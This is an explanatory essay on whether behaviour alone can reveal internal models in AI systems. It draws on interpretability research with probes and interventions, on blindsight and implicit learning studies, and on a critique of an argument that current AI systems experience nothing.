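# Can behaviour alone show that an AI system has internal models? The evidence from implicit cognition, theory and interpretability

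## What do "internal model", "representation" and "awareness" mean?

An internal model is a structure inside a system that reflects how some part of the world works and that the system can use to predict or plan. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers often ask whether a system has one, usually with only its behaviour as evidence. Suppose a rat, a person or a robot always finds its way through a certain maze. It might have a map and use it to plan a route. It might have stored a list of turns (left, left, right, left) that it follows from the entrance. Or it might follow the left-hand wall until it gets out, which works whenever the entrance and exit are both on the outer wall. If the left-hand wall runs along the shortest route, all three methods can produce the same moves, and someone watching from above cannot tell which one is being used.

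### The basic terms

Behavioural evidence is what a system does in response to inputs, including anything it says. It does not include observations of the system's internal states. Examples are a record of the maze agent's steps and turns, or of a chatbot's prompts and replies.

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its situation, history and goal, whatever mechanism carries out the rule. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(*a* | *h*, *g*), the probability of each action *a* given the goal *g* and the history *h* of the agent's observations and actions so far. The map-reader, the list-runner and the wall-follower have the same policy as long as they stay in their one maze, but each uses a different mechanism.

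A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. An internal model is a more structured representation that captures how something works. For example, an agent's stored note that the exit lies to the north is only a representation, but a map from which the agent can work out where an untried corridor leads is also an internal model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea of an internal model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting.

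A world model is an internal model of the system's environment, above all of what follows from each action. In Zhu's notation, one common kind is *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*), the probability of the next observation *o* given the history *h* and the action *a*. In a maze, for example, the policy picks a turn and the world model predicts what the agent will meet after it. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the model has to cover only what is sufficient for useful prediction and control, so it can include the maze's junctions and corridors but omit the colour of its walls. An agent is model-based if it chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, and model-free if it chooses by learned values or habits without predicting anything.

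The Shanghai team finds no consensus on what a "world model" is. It distinguishes researchers who want one mainly to understand the present situation from those who want one to predict the future. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately use a weaker definition than Craik's or Zhu's. They require only that a network represent the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions for later work. By that standard, an agent that only keeps track of where it is in the maze has a world model.

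Awareness is a subject's conscious access to a stimulus, a rule or a process, and researchers usually measure it by asking the subject. Someone who walks the maze while deep in conversation may be unable to say afterwards what guided them. This doesn't rule out any of the three mechanisms, because a person can use a map without noticing it. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that representations need not be conscious or open to introspection, and that the typical example in cognitive science is a map or feature detector that works below awareness.

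### When does an inner state count as a representation?

Philosophers have proposed several conditions, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys them and applies them to language models. The maze agent makes it easier to see what each condition requires.

The most basic requirement is that the state carry information. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state and the right background conditions, it is certain to be true. Looser versions require only that the state make it more likely. Yetman uses mutual information, *I*(*R*; *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*), which is the uncertainty about a feature *z* minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the state *R*. Suppose the route passes 16 junctions and the agent is equally likely to be at any of them. The uncertainty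 about its position is then 4 bits. A "you are here" marker on an internal map removes all 4, and a state that registers only which half of the route the agent is on removes 1. But the list-runner's step counter also removes all 4, because an agent that always starts at the entrance is always at the same junction after seven steps. The requirement is therefore easy to meet. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printing works.

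The state must therefore also help to cause the behaviour, a requirement that goes back to Jerry Fodor. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the underlying worry about a network trained on the board game Othello, and it also applies to the maze. An observer could find a record of past turns in the agent's memory, combine it with knowledge of the maze, and work out the agent's position. The observer would then credit the agent with knowledge of its position that only the observer has. The state's effect on behaviour must also depend on what it represents. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk, but that has nothing to do with the streets it shows. If someone changed the agent's map to show a corridor as closed, the agent should go another way.

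Yetman also requires that the state enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, but he does not require the behaviour to succeed. A walker who holds a map upside down will keep getting lost but still has a map. Similarly, a maze agent's repeated failure does not show that it lacks an internal map, since it may have a good one and use it badly.

Structural theories require that relations among the parts of a representation mirror relations among the things represented. The map meets this requirement for the whole maze. The list of turns meets it for a single route, since its entries are in the same order as the junctions, but it leaves out the side corridors. The wall-follower has no such structure. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that matching structure is not enough, because several different things can share one structure. The same map would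 fit an identical maze in another city, so something else must determine which maze it represents.

On other theories, a state's history determines what it represents. The state represents whatever it was selected to track. A toad, for example, has perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and it has them because they helped earlier toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for a network roughly what natural selection does for the toad, since it keeps the settings that reduce error. This condition does little to separate our three agents, because training could have produced the list or the wall-following rule just as well as the map. But it does add a standard of error. If somebody bricks up a corridor, a map that still shows it open no longer carries, in Dretske's strict sense, the information that the corridor is open, but on a theory based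 on function the map still represents the corridor as open and is therefore wrong.

Fodor also required representations to combine as beliefs do in everyday reasoning ("the exit is north, the north door is shut, so I'll go round by the east"). This condition applies more to belief than to maps, and some philosophers take belief to be a pattern in behaviour. All these conditions can be met to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may satisfy some of them a little. The list-runner is similar. Its counter carries information and drives its turns, but the counter fails as soon as the agent starts anywhere else.

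### Recoverable, encoded and used models

"The agent has a model of the maze" can mean that an observer could compute a model from the agent's behaviour (a recoverable model), that someone could read a model from the agent's internal states (an encoded model), or that an encoded model causes the behaviour it is supposed to explain (a used model).

A model can be recoverable from an agent's behaviour without being encoded in the agent. Anyone who logs the wall-follower's moves from enough starting points can draw a plan of the walls it touched, but the wall-follower itself contains only a rule about walls.

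A harder case is an agent with a huge table that lists which way to turn at every junction for every goal. One could calculate a map from the table, but it is unclear whether the table itself encodes one. Li and colleagues address this kind of problem by limiting how much computation can be used to extract a model. They say a network contains a world model only if a simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal states to the states of the model. They add that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table, and that it would be unhelpful to call this a model of the game. They also want to exclude models that can be read directly from the data. For example, finding a floor plan inside the maze agent shows very little if the agent received a floor plan as input.

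A network can also encode a model without using it. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose later stages read one half of its internal state while the world model lies in the other half. They therefore treat causal effect as a separate condition. Researchers look for an encoded model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. They then use an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state, to test whether the network uses the model. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that receive a maze as text and write out the path. They found internal features that stood for individual connections between squares, and altering such a feature could make the network trace a path as though it were in a different maze. Earlier work on similar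 networks had found encoded connections but could not show that any feature affected the path. Spies and colleagues suspect that the older method also disturbed other information, which would make the earlier result weak evidence that the networks didn't use the model.

An observer also can't always recover an internal model from behaviour, even when the system uses that model. For example, if an agent plans with a complete map but only ever travels from one entrance to one exit, its behaviour reveals only one route.

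*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes a real counterpart to the maze agent. The researchers trained agents that could sense only their own movement to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents reached the goal in about 95% of trials in houses that were new to them, and they spent most of each trip close to a wall, so from outside they look like wall-followers. Yet the researchers could decode a rough floor plan from the agents' memory. They also copied the memory of an agent that had finished a trip into another agent of the same design, then had the second agent make the same trip. The recipient took shortcuts and scored 85% on a measure that compares each path with the shortest one, against the donor's 63%. Recipients of a blank memory, which are the fairer comparison, scored 13 points lower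 than recipients of a real one.

So the memory encodes something map-like, and an agent of that design can use it. It is less clear whether the donor used the map on its own trip, because the recipient had its own training and could have learned then how to read the memory it received. Small changes in the set-up also changed what the agents learned. An agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths; it succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. Wijmans and colleagues also could not find conclusive evidence of a decodable map in agents with a depth camera, which gave them more information.

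### Two senses of "implicit"

Psychologists call cognition implicit when it guides behaviour without awareness. *The illusion of AI consciousness*, an essay by neuroscientists in The Transmitter, gives the example of professional baseball players, who can often anticipate a pitch from the pitcher's body movements without being aware of the cues they use.

In machine learning, "implicit" describes how a system is built. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, contrasts explicit world models, which have a separate component for predicting what happens next, with implicit ones, whose predictive structure lies somewhere in the network without such a component. When Wijmans and colleagues write of "implicit" maps, they mean that nobody gave the agent a mapping module. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026)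 defines the terms differently. There, an explicit model is a simulator that people program by hand and an implicit one is a model that a network learns, so a learned prediction component is explicit by Oh's definition but implicit by this one. Engineers use "model-free" for training methods that build no explicit predictive model, as Zhu explains, but agents trained that way sometimes develop internal maps.

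The psychological and engineering senses of "internal model" are independent. A car's navigation system stores its map as a separate component, but nobody supposes the system is aware of the map. A person picturing the floor plan of their childhood home is aware of the plan, though no one installed it as a separate part.

Confusing the two makes the argument from neuroscience look stronger than it is. The Transmitter essay argues that because people do complex, goal-directed things without awareness, fluent behaviour is no evidence that an AI system experiences anything. This argument is only about awareness. It doesn't show that a language model's behaviour is no evidence of an internal model. A reader might draw that conclusion because people do these things implicitly and a language model has at best an implicit world model, but "implicit" means something different in each claim. The batter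 is unaware of the cues, but nothing in the example suggests that he lacks a model of how pitches move. If anything, it suggests that he has one, since the essay describes a brain that constantly extracts and uses information outside awareness, and carrying information and causing behaviour are two of the conditions on representation. The essay does leave room for this confusion when it warns against treating fluent performance as "evidence of a mind". For Goldstein and Levinstein, whether a system has a mind is first of all a question about beliefs, desires and intentions, and a test of awareness measures none of these.

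### Proof and probability

An observation can make a claim much more probable without proving it. Suppose an observer thinks the maze agent is equally likely to be a map-reader, a list-runner or a wall-follower. Watching it walk the usual route doesn't change these probabilities, because all three would walk that route. The observer then starts it from an unfamiliar junction and sends it to a room in the middle whose walls are not connected to any others. If a map-reader would get there nine times in ten, and each of the other two would get there one time in ten by luck, the agent's arrival raises the probability that it has a map from 33% to 82%. A second success, with a new start and a new goal of the same kind, raises it to about 98%.

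Wijmans and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their blind agents. They used a wall-following program and specified in advance whether it should go left or right at each wall. The program scored 46% on path efficiency, while the agents scored 63%. The gap is evidence against plain wall-following, but it does not show what the agents were doing instead.

The 98% isn't proof either, because it depends on which candidates are considered. If we add the agent with the huge table of turns and give all four mechanisms equal probability at the start, the same two successes leave the map and the table at about 49% each. Further successes will never favour one over the other, since both predict every success. The observer may still have reasons to favour the map from the start. With 16 junctions, the table needs 240 entries, one for each pair of start and goal, and something would have had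 to fill them all in. But those reasons concern how such an agent could have come to exist, which the record of its moves doesn't show.

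## What can people do without being aware of it?

The Transmitter essay's warning about AI depends on the claim that people can do complicated things without awareness. The evidence comes from patients who respond to objects they say they cannot see, volunteers who learn patterns they cannot describe, and a man with amnesia who got better at a task he could not remember doing. Hardly anyone doubts that these people performed as described, but there is disagreement about whether they were really unaware.

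### Seeing without reporting it

Most visual information reaches the rest of the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1. People who lose V1 on one side usually say they are blind in the opposite half of their visual field. In the 1960s the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed V1 from a rhesus monkey named Helen. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls that she seemed completely blind when he met her a year later, as Weiskrantz's student. He knew that an older pathway from her eyes to her midbrain was intact, and that frogs see with theirs. So he played with her and gave her a treat whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. But if something frightened her she stumbled about as if in the dark again, and Humphrey suspected that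 she still doubted she could see.

Nobody could ask Helen about this, so Weiskrantz turned to a human patient, DB, who had lost V1 on one side to surgery. DB said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz asked him to guess anyway, DB guessed well where an object was, which way a line sloped, and whether a figure was an X or an O. DB was surprised by his success. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight. But Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, notes that DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, and that Weiskrantz eventually decided DB could not perceive shapes at all. DB had probably told X from O by the slope of their lines.

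Patient TN lost his primary visual cortex (V1) on both sides after two strokes. In daily life he uses a stick and needs someone to guide him. In *Neural correlates of body and face perception*, Van den Stock, Tamietto and colleagues (2014) flashed small white circles at 64 positions across his visual field, and he reported none of them. Yet Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) described him walking unaided down a corridor and steering round the obstacles in it. *Audiovisual Association Learning in the Absence of Primary Visual Cortex* reports that he has "intact visual navigation skill", although he cannot perceive colour, movement or the shape of objects by sight alone.

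Van den Stock and colleagues also showed TN 120 pictures of bodies, faces, butterflies, cars and meaningless patterns, and asked him to guess whether each one was a body. He said yes to 13 of the 24 bodies and to 17 of the 96 other pictures. This is equivalent to picking out the body about 76% of the time if he had to choose between a body and something else. When they asked him to find any of the other categories, he did no better than chance. He said he noticed only changes in the screen's brightness. The pictures had the same average brightness, so he could not have used it to identify the bodies.

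### How caution can look like blindness

Critics have argued since the early 1980s that blindsight patients can see, but only very poorly, and that they are reluctant to call it seeing. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of perceptual decisions, shows how this could happen.

Suppose we can measure activity in someone's visual system on a single scale. The activity varies from trial to trial because the system is noisy. When there is no stimulus, the levels form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stimulus moves the whole curve up by an amount called *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures the person's sensitivity. If an experimenter asks "Did you see anything?", the person says yes only when the level passes a threshold called the criterion. People can set the criterion high or low, depending on how sure they want to be before saying yes.

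Take a sensitivity of *d′* = 1.5 and a cautious criterion of 2.5. On stimulus trials the level averages 1.5, so it has to be a full standard deviation above its average to pass the criterion. This happens on about 16% of trials. Now suppose that the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the person has to say which. This is a two-alternative forced choice. The criterion no longer matters, because the person can simply pick the interval with the higher level. The difference between the two levels has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a correct choice is Φ(1.5/√2) = Φ(1.06), or about 86%. (Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.)

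| | Neutral criterion (0.75) | Cautious criterion (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when there is a stimulus | 77% | 16% |
| Says "yes" when there is none | 23% | 0.6% |
| Correct in a yes-or-no test with half the trials blank | 77% | 58% |
| Correct in a forced choice | 86% | 86% |

With the cautious criterion, the person looks nearly blind in a yes-or-no test but does well at guessing. Even on the trials where they would deny seeing anything in either interval, they would choose correctly about 83% of the time.

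Suppose that in one of those trials the stimulus produces a level of 1.8 and the blank interval a level of 0.3. Neither passes 2.5, so the person reports nothing, but they pick the right interval. The 1.8 may have come with a faint experience that the person did not think worth calling "seeing". Or levels below 2.5 may produce no experience at all, although the brain can still use them to steer a guess. Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, call the threshold a response criterion in the first case and a perceptual criterion in the second. Both predict 16% and 86%, because the calculation does not involve experience. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as what happens when the experimenter rewords the question.

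### Is blindsight just very poor sight?

Phillips believes that it is. He thinks the patients have strange and severely degraded conscious vision, which they rarely acknowledge. Much of his case concerns GY, the most studied patient, who lost almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey estimated GY's criterion at about 2 in yes-or-no tasks and about 0 in forced choices, measured from the neutral point midway between the two curves. The cautious criterion in our example is 1.75 on that scale, so GY was slightly more cautious in yes-or-no tasks than our imaginary subject.

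GY's responses also depended on the wording of the instructions. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus in his blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He almost never did, but when they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded over large parts of the same area. In another experiment, he had to say in which of two intervals a small black circle had flashed. When he knew where to expect it, he was right on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another. He reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials, respectively, and said he was "seeing a lot".

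The number of answer options can also affect what patients report. A patient known as SL first had to label each trial "seen" or "guessed", and later used a four-level scale of experience. Her "guesses" turned out to have included weak experiences, and when she reported no experience, she performed at chance. TN's examiners may also have encouraged him to be cautious. In the test with the white circles, Van den Stock and colleagues told him to report only "normal" conscious perception and to ignore a "feeling" that something had appeared.

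Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but reply that this awareness often can't explain their performance. They point out that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks yet reported awareness on more than half the trials, so she cannot have been aware of the feature she had to judge. TN's brightness changes are a similar case. A patient might even infer from a movement of their own eyes that something has appeared, without experiencing the thing itself.

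Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which Lau and others weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he scored equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. General tiredness or timidity can't explain this difference, since it was the same man in the same session. GY also bet money on his answers. He bet high equally often on both sides, but his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on the blind side.

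Phillips answers that people can score equally well while seeing different things. For example, a colour-blind driver can read a traffic light by the position of the lamp, and a driver who cannot recognise shapes can read it by colour. GY's experiences on the blind side may be so unlike ordinary vision that he applies a stricter standard before he calls them seeing. GY once compared them to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Michel and Lau find this explanation ad hoc. Studies suggest that healthy people are not very good at keeping separate standards for different places, and GY's caution would have to affect his reports without affecting how often he bet high.

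Azzopardi and Cowey separated GY's sensitivity from his criterion and found that, for moving stimuli, he was equally sensitive in yes-or-no and forced-choice tests, as Phillips would predict. But for stationary stimuli he was more sensitive in the forced-choice test, even after they allowed for the advantage of comparing two intervals. Phillips, following a later suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey, proposes that GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it was. Michel and Lau agree that the criterion may have varied, but think it did so because GY had no experience of the stimulus to keep it steady.

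Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, rely on forced choices being free of response bias. On its own, this seems to me the weakest of the replies, because a forced choice shows that the patient has the information, which Phillips does not deny. The claim that the patient had no experience of it still rests on yes-or-no answers, which can be biased. They also argue that the awareness patients do report is indirect and lacks the character of seeing, which is closer to the real disagreement.

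Michel and Lau concede that a complete absence of awareness may be difficult to establish. They defend the weaker claim that patients report much less awareness than people with normal sight who perform equally well. The gap between 43% and 3% is good evidence that the reports differ, but it is unclear whether the reports reflect experience or caution. The stronger claim, that blindsight patients experience nothing, has less support than its place in textbooks suggests.

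### Learning patterns without being able to state them

Healthy people also seem to pick up knowledge that they cannot express. In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber had volunteers memorise strings of letters without telling them that the strings followed rules. A simpler set of rules than Reber's might require each string to begin with M, continue with one or more Ts and end with V, which would allow MTTV but not MVT. He then told the volunteers that there were rules and asked them to judge which new strings followed them. People in such experiments typically judge 60 to 70% of the strings correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but can say little about the rules.

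In 1987, Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer found something similar with movements. A light came on in one of four positions, and volunteers pressed the key beneath it as fast as they could. Those who saw the positions follow a repeating sequence of ten speeded up much more than those who saw random positions. So did patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, who reported no awareness of the repetition.

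David Shanks and his colleagues have long argued that the tests of awareness in such studies are too weak, partly because they may test for the wrong knowledge. Someone who has noticed that V never comes before T can reject MVT without knowing the full rules. If the experimenter asks only about the rules, this person will say they don't know them, and will count as unaware despite using conscious knowledge. Michel's *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* cites Newell and Shanks's remedy, which is to test awareness of exactly the information people need for the task.

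Awareness tests are also noisy. Suppose people consciously recognise enough fragments to score 60% on average on a test with 20 yes-or-no questions. A person needs 15 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and these people will manage that only about 13% of the time. A researcher who tests each person separately will therefore classify most of them as unaware, although they all have some conscious knowledge.

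Defenders of implicit learning point to experiments, described in Augusto's *Unconscious knowledge* (2011), in which Reber and others changed the letters but kept the underlying grammar. People's earlier learning still helped them somewhat, which is difficult to explain if they had learned only that certain letters go together. The benefit is usually incomplete, though, so part of what they learn seems to be about the particular letters. Augusto also notes that many kinds of unconscious knowledge survive amnesia, and that most native speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state.

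The reaction-time results face a more direct challenge. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* that people can recall fragments of the sequence even in experiments designed to prevent conscious learning, that patients with severe amnesia can too, and that this knowledge accounts for much of the gain in speed. A defender of unconscious learning could reply that people may notice a fragment because they have already learned it without awareness. A test at the end of the experiment cannot show whether the learning or the awareness came first.

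Michel also uses Newell and Shanks's rule against the sceptics. In an experiment by Peters and Lau, healthy volunteers judged which way a striped patch was tilted in each of two brief intervals, then bet on the judgement they trusted more. Unknown to them, one interval sometimes contained no patch. If they had perceived the tilt without awareness, they should have judged it better than chance while betting at random. Instead, whenever they could judge the tilt, they also tended to bet on the interval with the patch. Sceptics took this as evidence that the volunteers had consciously seen the tilt. But volunteers who glimpsed a greyish blob would have reason to bet on that interval even if they were unaware of the tilt. So a test that measures awareness of the wrong thing can overstate awareness as easily as miss it.

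### H.M. and the mirror

After surgery on both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, the patient H.M. forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, recount that he improved over three days, although each day he neither remembered the task nor found it familiar. Textbooks often cite this as proof that motor skill is separate from conscious knowledge.

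Stanley and Krakauer object that somebody explained the task to H.M. every time. He used that knowledge while he drew and forgot it later. They make the same point about amnesic patients who learned to use unfamiliar tools. These patients improved with practice, but only when the researchers told them again each day what the tools were for. On this view, H.M. kept only smoother and more accurate movement from one day to the next, which is one part of a skill.

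Later experiments suggest that conscious strategy accounts for most of the learning in tasks like this. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) had 12 healthy people move a cursor to targets for an hour a day over five days, with the cursor's movements mirror-reversed. To hit a target, they had to aim 45° away from it. Before each movement they tapped where they meant to aim, and the researchers counted any difference between this and the actual movement as implicit. On the first day people deliberately aimed 40.5° away on average, and the implicit part added 8.0°. By the fifth day the deliberate part was 43.6° and the implicit part had shrunk to 2.2°, which could not be distinguished from zero. Tsay and colleagues attribute more than 90% of learning in mirror tasks to explicit strategy.

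The automatic part of the motor system may even hinder learning. If a cursor lands to the left of its target, people naturally correct by moving the hand further right, but in a mirror this sends the cursor further left. Wang and Taylor, in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, isolated this tendency by showing people a cursor they could not steer and telling them to ignore it. Their hands still drifted in the direction that would make mirror errors worse. Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026), in *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, found that implicit processes did not help people learn even a small mirror reversal of 20°, which they tested on half of their 42 participants.

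Wilterson and Taylor themselves ask how H.M. could then have improved. Tsay and colleagues suggest that he used explicit strategies within each session, even though he forgot them afterwards. That could explain why he got better during a session, but it less easily explains why his improvement carried over to the next day. The instructions don't easily explain this either, because he also had them on the first day. The newer experiments also differ from his task. Tracing a star is slow and allows constant correction, whereas Wilterson and Taylor's volunteers made quick single movements and had to state their aim each time, which may have encouraged them to use a strategy.

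*Amnesia Associated with Bilateral Hippocampal and Bilateral Basal Ganglia Lesions* reports that some people with amnesia from herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, also learn and retain procedures. The study's main patient, who also had damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, kept less of his improvement than other amnesic patients did. So H.M. remains good evidence that people can retain part of a skill without remembering how they acquired it, but he is poor evidence that they can perform it without awareness, because he presumably knew while he was drawing that he was trying to trace a star.

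### Report is behaviour too

*Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* (Lane, Liou and colleagues, 2024) describes JK, an athlete in Taiwan who lost his sight in a car accident in 2009, aged 20, but could still hit a handball. People noticed, brain scans showed no damage to V1, and he was accused of fraud and found guilty. JK said he sometimes saw a patch of yellow, but it lagged behind the ball and seemed to hover in front of him after the ball had hit him in the forehead. He had to ignore the patch to play well.

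The court had to decide whether to rely on what JK did with his arm or on what he said about his eyes. Lane and colleagues tried to settle the matter by comparing his brain activity with that of healthy people, and their results were consistent with his account. One of their measures was the P300, an electrical response that some researchers regard as a signature of conscious perception. But researchers could link a brain signal to conscious perception only by comparing it with what people say they perceive, or with some other response they make.

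Nobody directly observed a lack of awareness in DB, GY or Reber's volunteers either. Researchers inferred it from a spoken answer, a button press or a bet, and gave that answer more weight than the pointing, sorting or walking that seemed to contradict it. The case against inferring awareness from behaviour therefore relies on treating these answers, which are also behaviour, as evidence of whether people are aware.

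## Does acting without awareness show that no internal model is needed?

The Transmitter published its essay on AI and unconscious processing in June 2026. The essay is by Vanessa Hadid and Karim Jerbi of the Université de Montréal and John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins, who also co-wrote the critique of the H.M. story. They don't set out their argument formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People can do complex, goal-directed and even emotionally responsive things without awareness.
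2. Such behaviour therefore does not imply experience.
3. A chatbot's fluent, sympathetic replies are behaviour of this kind.
4. So the replies are not evidence that the chatbot experiences anything.
5. Consciousness is widely thought to depend on a sustained, recurrent exchange of information across the brain, in a system that also represents its own states.
6. Current AI systems do not work like this. They learn statistical patterns.
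7. So current AI systems experience nothing.

### From "no evidence" to "no experience"

The essay's examples of acting without awareness are mostly brief and narrow. A guest at a crowded party is jostled and steadies her drink without noticing. People with blindsight sometimes identify the emotion on a face they say they can't see. But the guest knows that she is at a party and holding a drink, and the patient knows that someone has asked a question. No patient in this literature has held a long, sympathetic conversation without being aware of anything. People can also reason without conscious access to the processes behind their reasoning, as the essay notes, but someone who can't say how she reached an answer may still be conscious of the question and the answer. The human cases therefore give only weak support to the claim that a long, sympathetic conversation is behaviour "of this kind".

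Such behaviour could make experience more probable even if it doesn't prove it. Blindsight shows at most that behaviour can occur without experience, not that it often does.

A chatbot's training is a better reason to distrust its sympathy, because a system that has learned from vast amounts of human writing would probably produce caring sentences whether or not it felt anything. Suppose that a system that has experiences would write such a reply 99% of the time and a system without them 95% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has experiences should raise this to only 10.4% after reading the reply. The essay also mentions training, and this argument doesn't depend on blindsight.

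The essay concludes both that "there is no evidence" that AI systems experience anything and that nothing in them experiences loneliness or care. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because if fluent replies can't reveal experience, they can't reveal its absence either. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent, but not conscious*, has the same problem. In it, Hadid notes that scientists and philosophers still debate whether computation could produce experience, while Jerbi says that current AI systems "do not feel anything".

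The denial therefore depends on disputed premises about architecture. The essay concedes that there is no consensus on how consciousness arises. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, passes information forward through its layers to produce each fragment of a word, but it then uses that fragment as input for the next. Whether this counts as recurrence depends on the theory of consciousness. The essay also describes what these systems do as "mathematical optimization", but optimisation is how training sets the connections in a network. Researchers would have to study the trained network to find out whether it monitors its own states.

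According to Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom the essay cites, has suggested a different premise, that consciousness might require biology. If he is right, no change of architecture would be enough to make an AI system conscious. But blindsight can't support this premise, since the patients are biological whether or not they are aware of a stimulus.

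### From awareness to internal models

The essay's argument is only about awareness. It would apply to internal models only if people who act without awareness also act without a model, but the usual explanations of these cases assume nearly the opposite.

The essay explains blindsight using Stanislas Dehaene's theory that people perceive something consciously when the brain broadcasts the information widely. In blindsight the broadcast fails, but more local processing continues. On this account, when DB correctly guessed the position of something he said he couldn't see, some state in his brain still represented its position and guided his answer. This representation is not yet an internal model, because registering where something is doesn't involve predicting anything.

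Research on movement comes closer to an internal model. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* describes an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer in which people moved a cursor to a target while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path by a fixed angle. After one such trial, the experimenters told them to aim to one side to cancel the rotation, which worked immediately. But over the following trials the cursor gradually drifted away from the target again, even though the rotation and the instruction stayed the same.

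The traditional explanation is that the brain contains a forward model, which predicts the sensory result of each movement. When people aimed to one side, the forward model predicted that the cursor would go where they aimed, but the cursor went to the target. They had done the task perfectly, but the brain treated the mismatch as an error and kept correcting for it. On this explanation, a process outside awareness uses an internal model. *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* describes implicit motor learning in general as the updating of internal models without conscious effort.

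Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, tested whether such a prediction could come from the outgoing motor command. Volunteers controlled a cursor by pushing on a handle that did not move. The cursor followed a rotated path, which the volunteers had been told to ignore, but they adapted to it anyway. Because their hands stayed still, signals about changing hand position can't easily explain this adaptation, but a prediction based on the command to push could.

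In 2021, Krakauer, Alkis Hadjiosif and Adrian Haith questioned the traditional explanation. They argued that errors may directly adjust the policy that controls movement, without a forward model in between. They used mirror-reversed feedback, under which implicit adaptation makes errors larger, and found that the pattern of these errors fitted direct adjustment better than a forward model. If they are right, at least some unconscious learning proceeds without a predictive model. But their evidence for this is the way the errors grew, because the volunteers' lack of awareness was compatible with both theories.

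In *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, Guest and Martin raise a more general objection to explaining behaviour by inner representations. They complain that researchers posit a "cognitive map" in the brain without explaining what reads it or how it comes to mean anything. The explanation seems to need a small navigator inside the head, whose abilities would also need explaining. This is a reason to ask for a mechanism whenever somebody posits a map. But the objection applies equally to conscious and unconscious maps, so it doesn't make awareness a better guide to whether a system has a map.

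### Robots, a steam engine and a fielder

A better way to show that a task needs no model is to find something that does it without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built several such machines at MIT in the 1980s and described them in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Most mobile robots of the time built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks instead gave his robots layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once, each connecting sensors to motors.

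His first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured the distance to nearby objects about once a second. In the bottom layer, one program stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with closer objects pushing harder. It added up the forces and turned the robot in the resulting direction. With only this layer, Allen could stand in a room and move away from anyone who approached. A second layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the sum as a pull, so that the robot wandered without hitting things. A third made the robot look for distant places and head for them, correcting its course when the lower layers pushed it aside.

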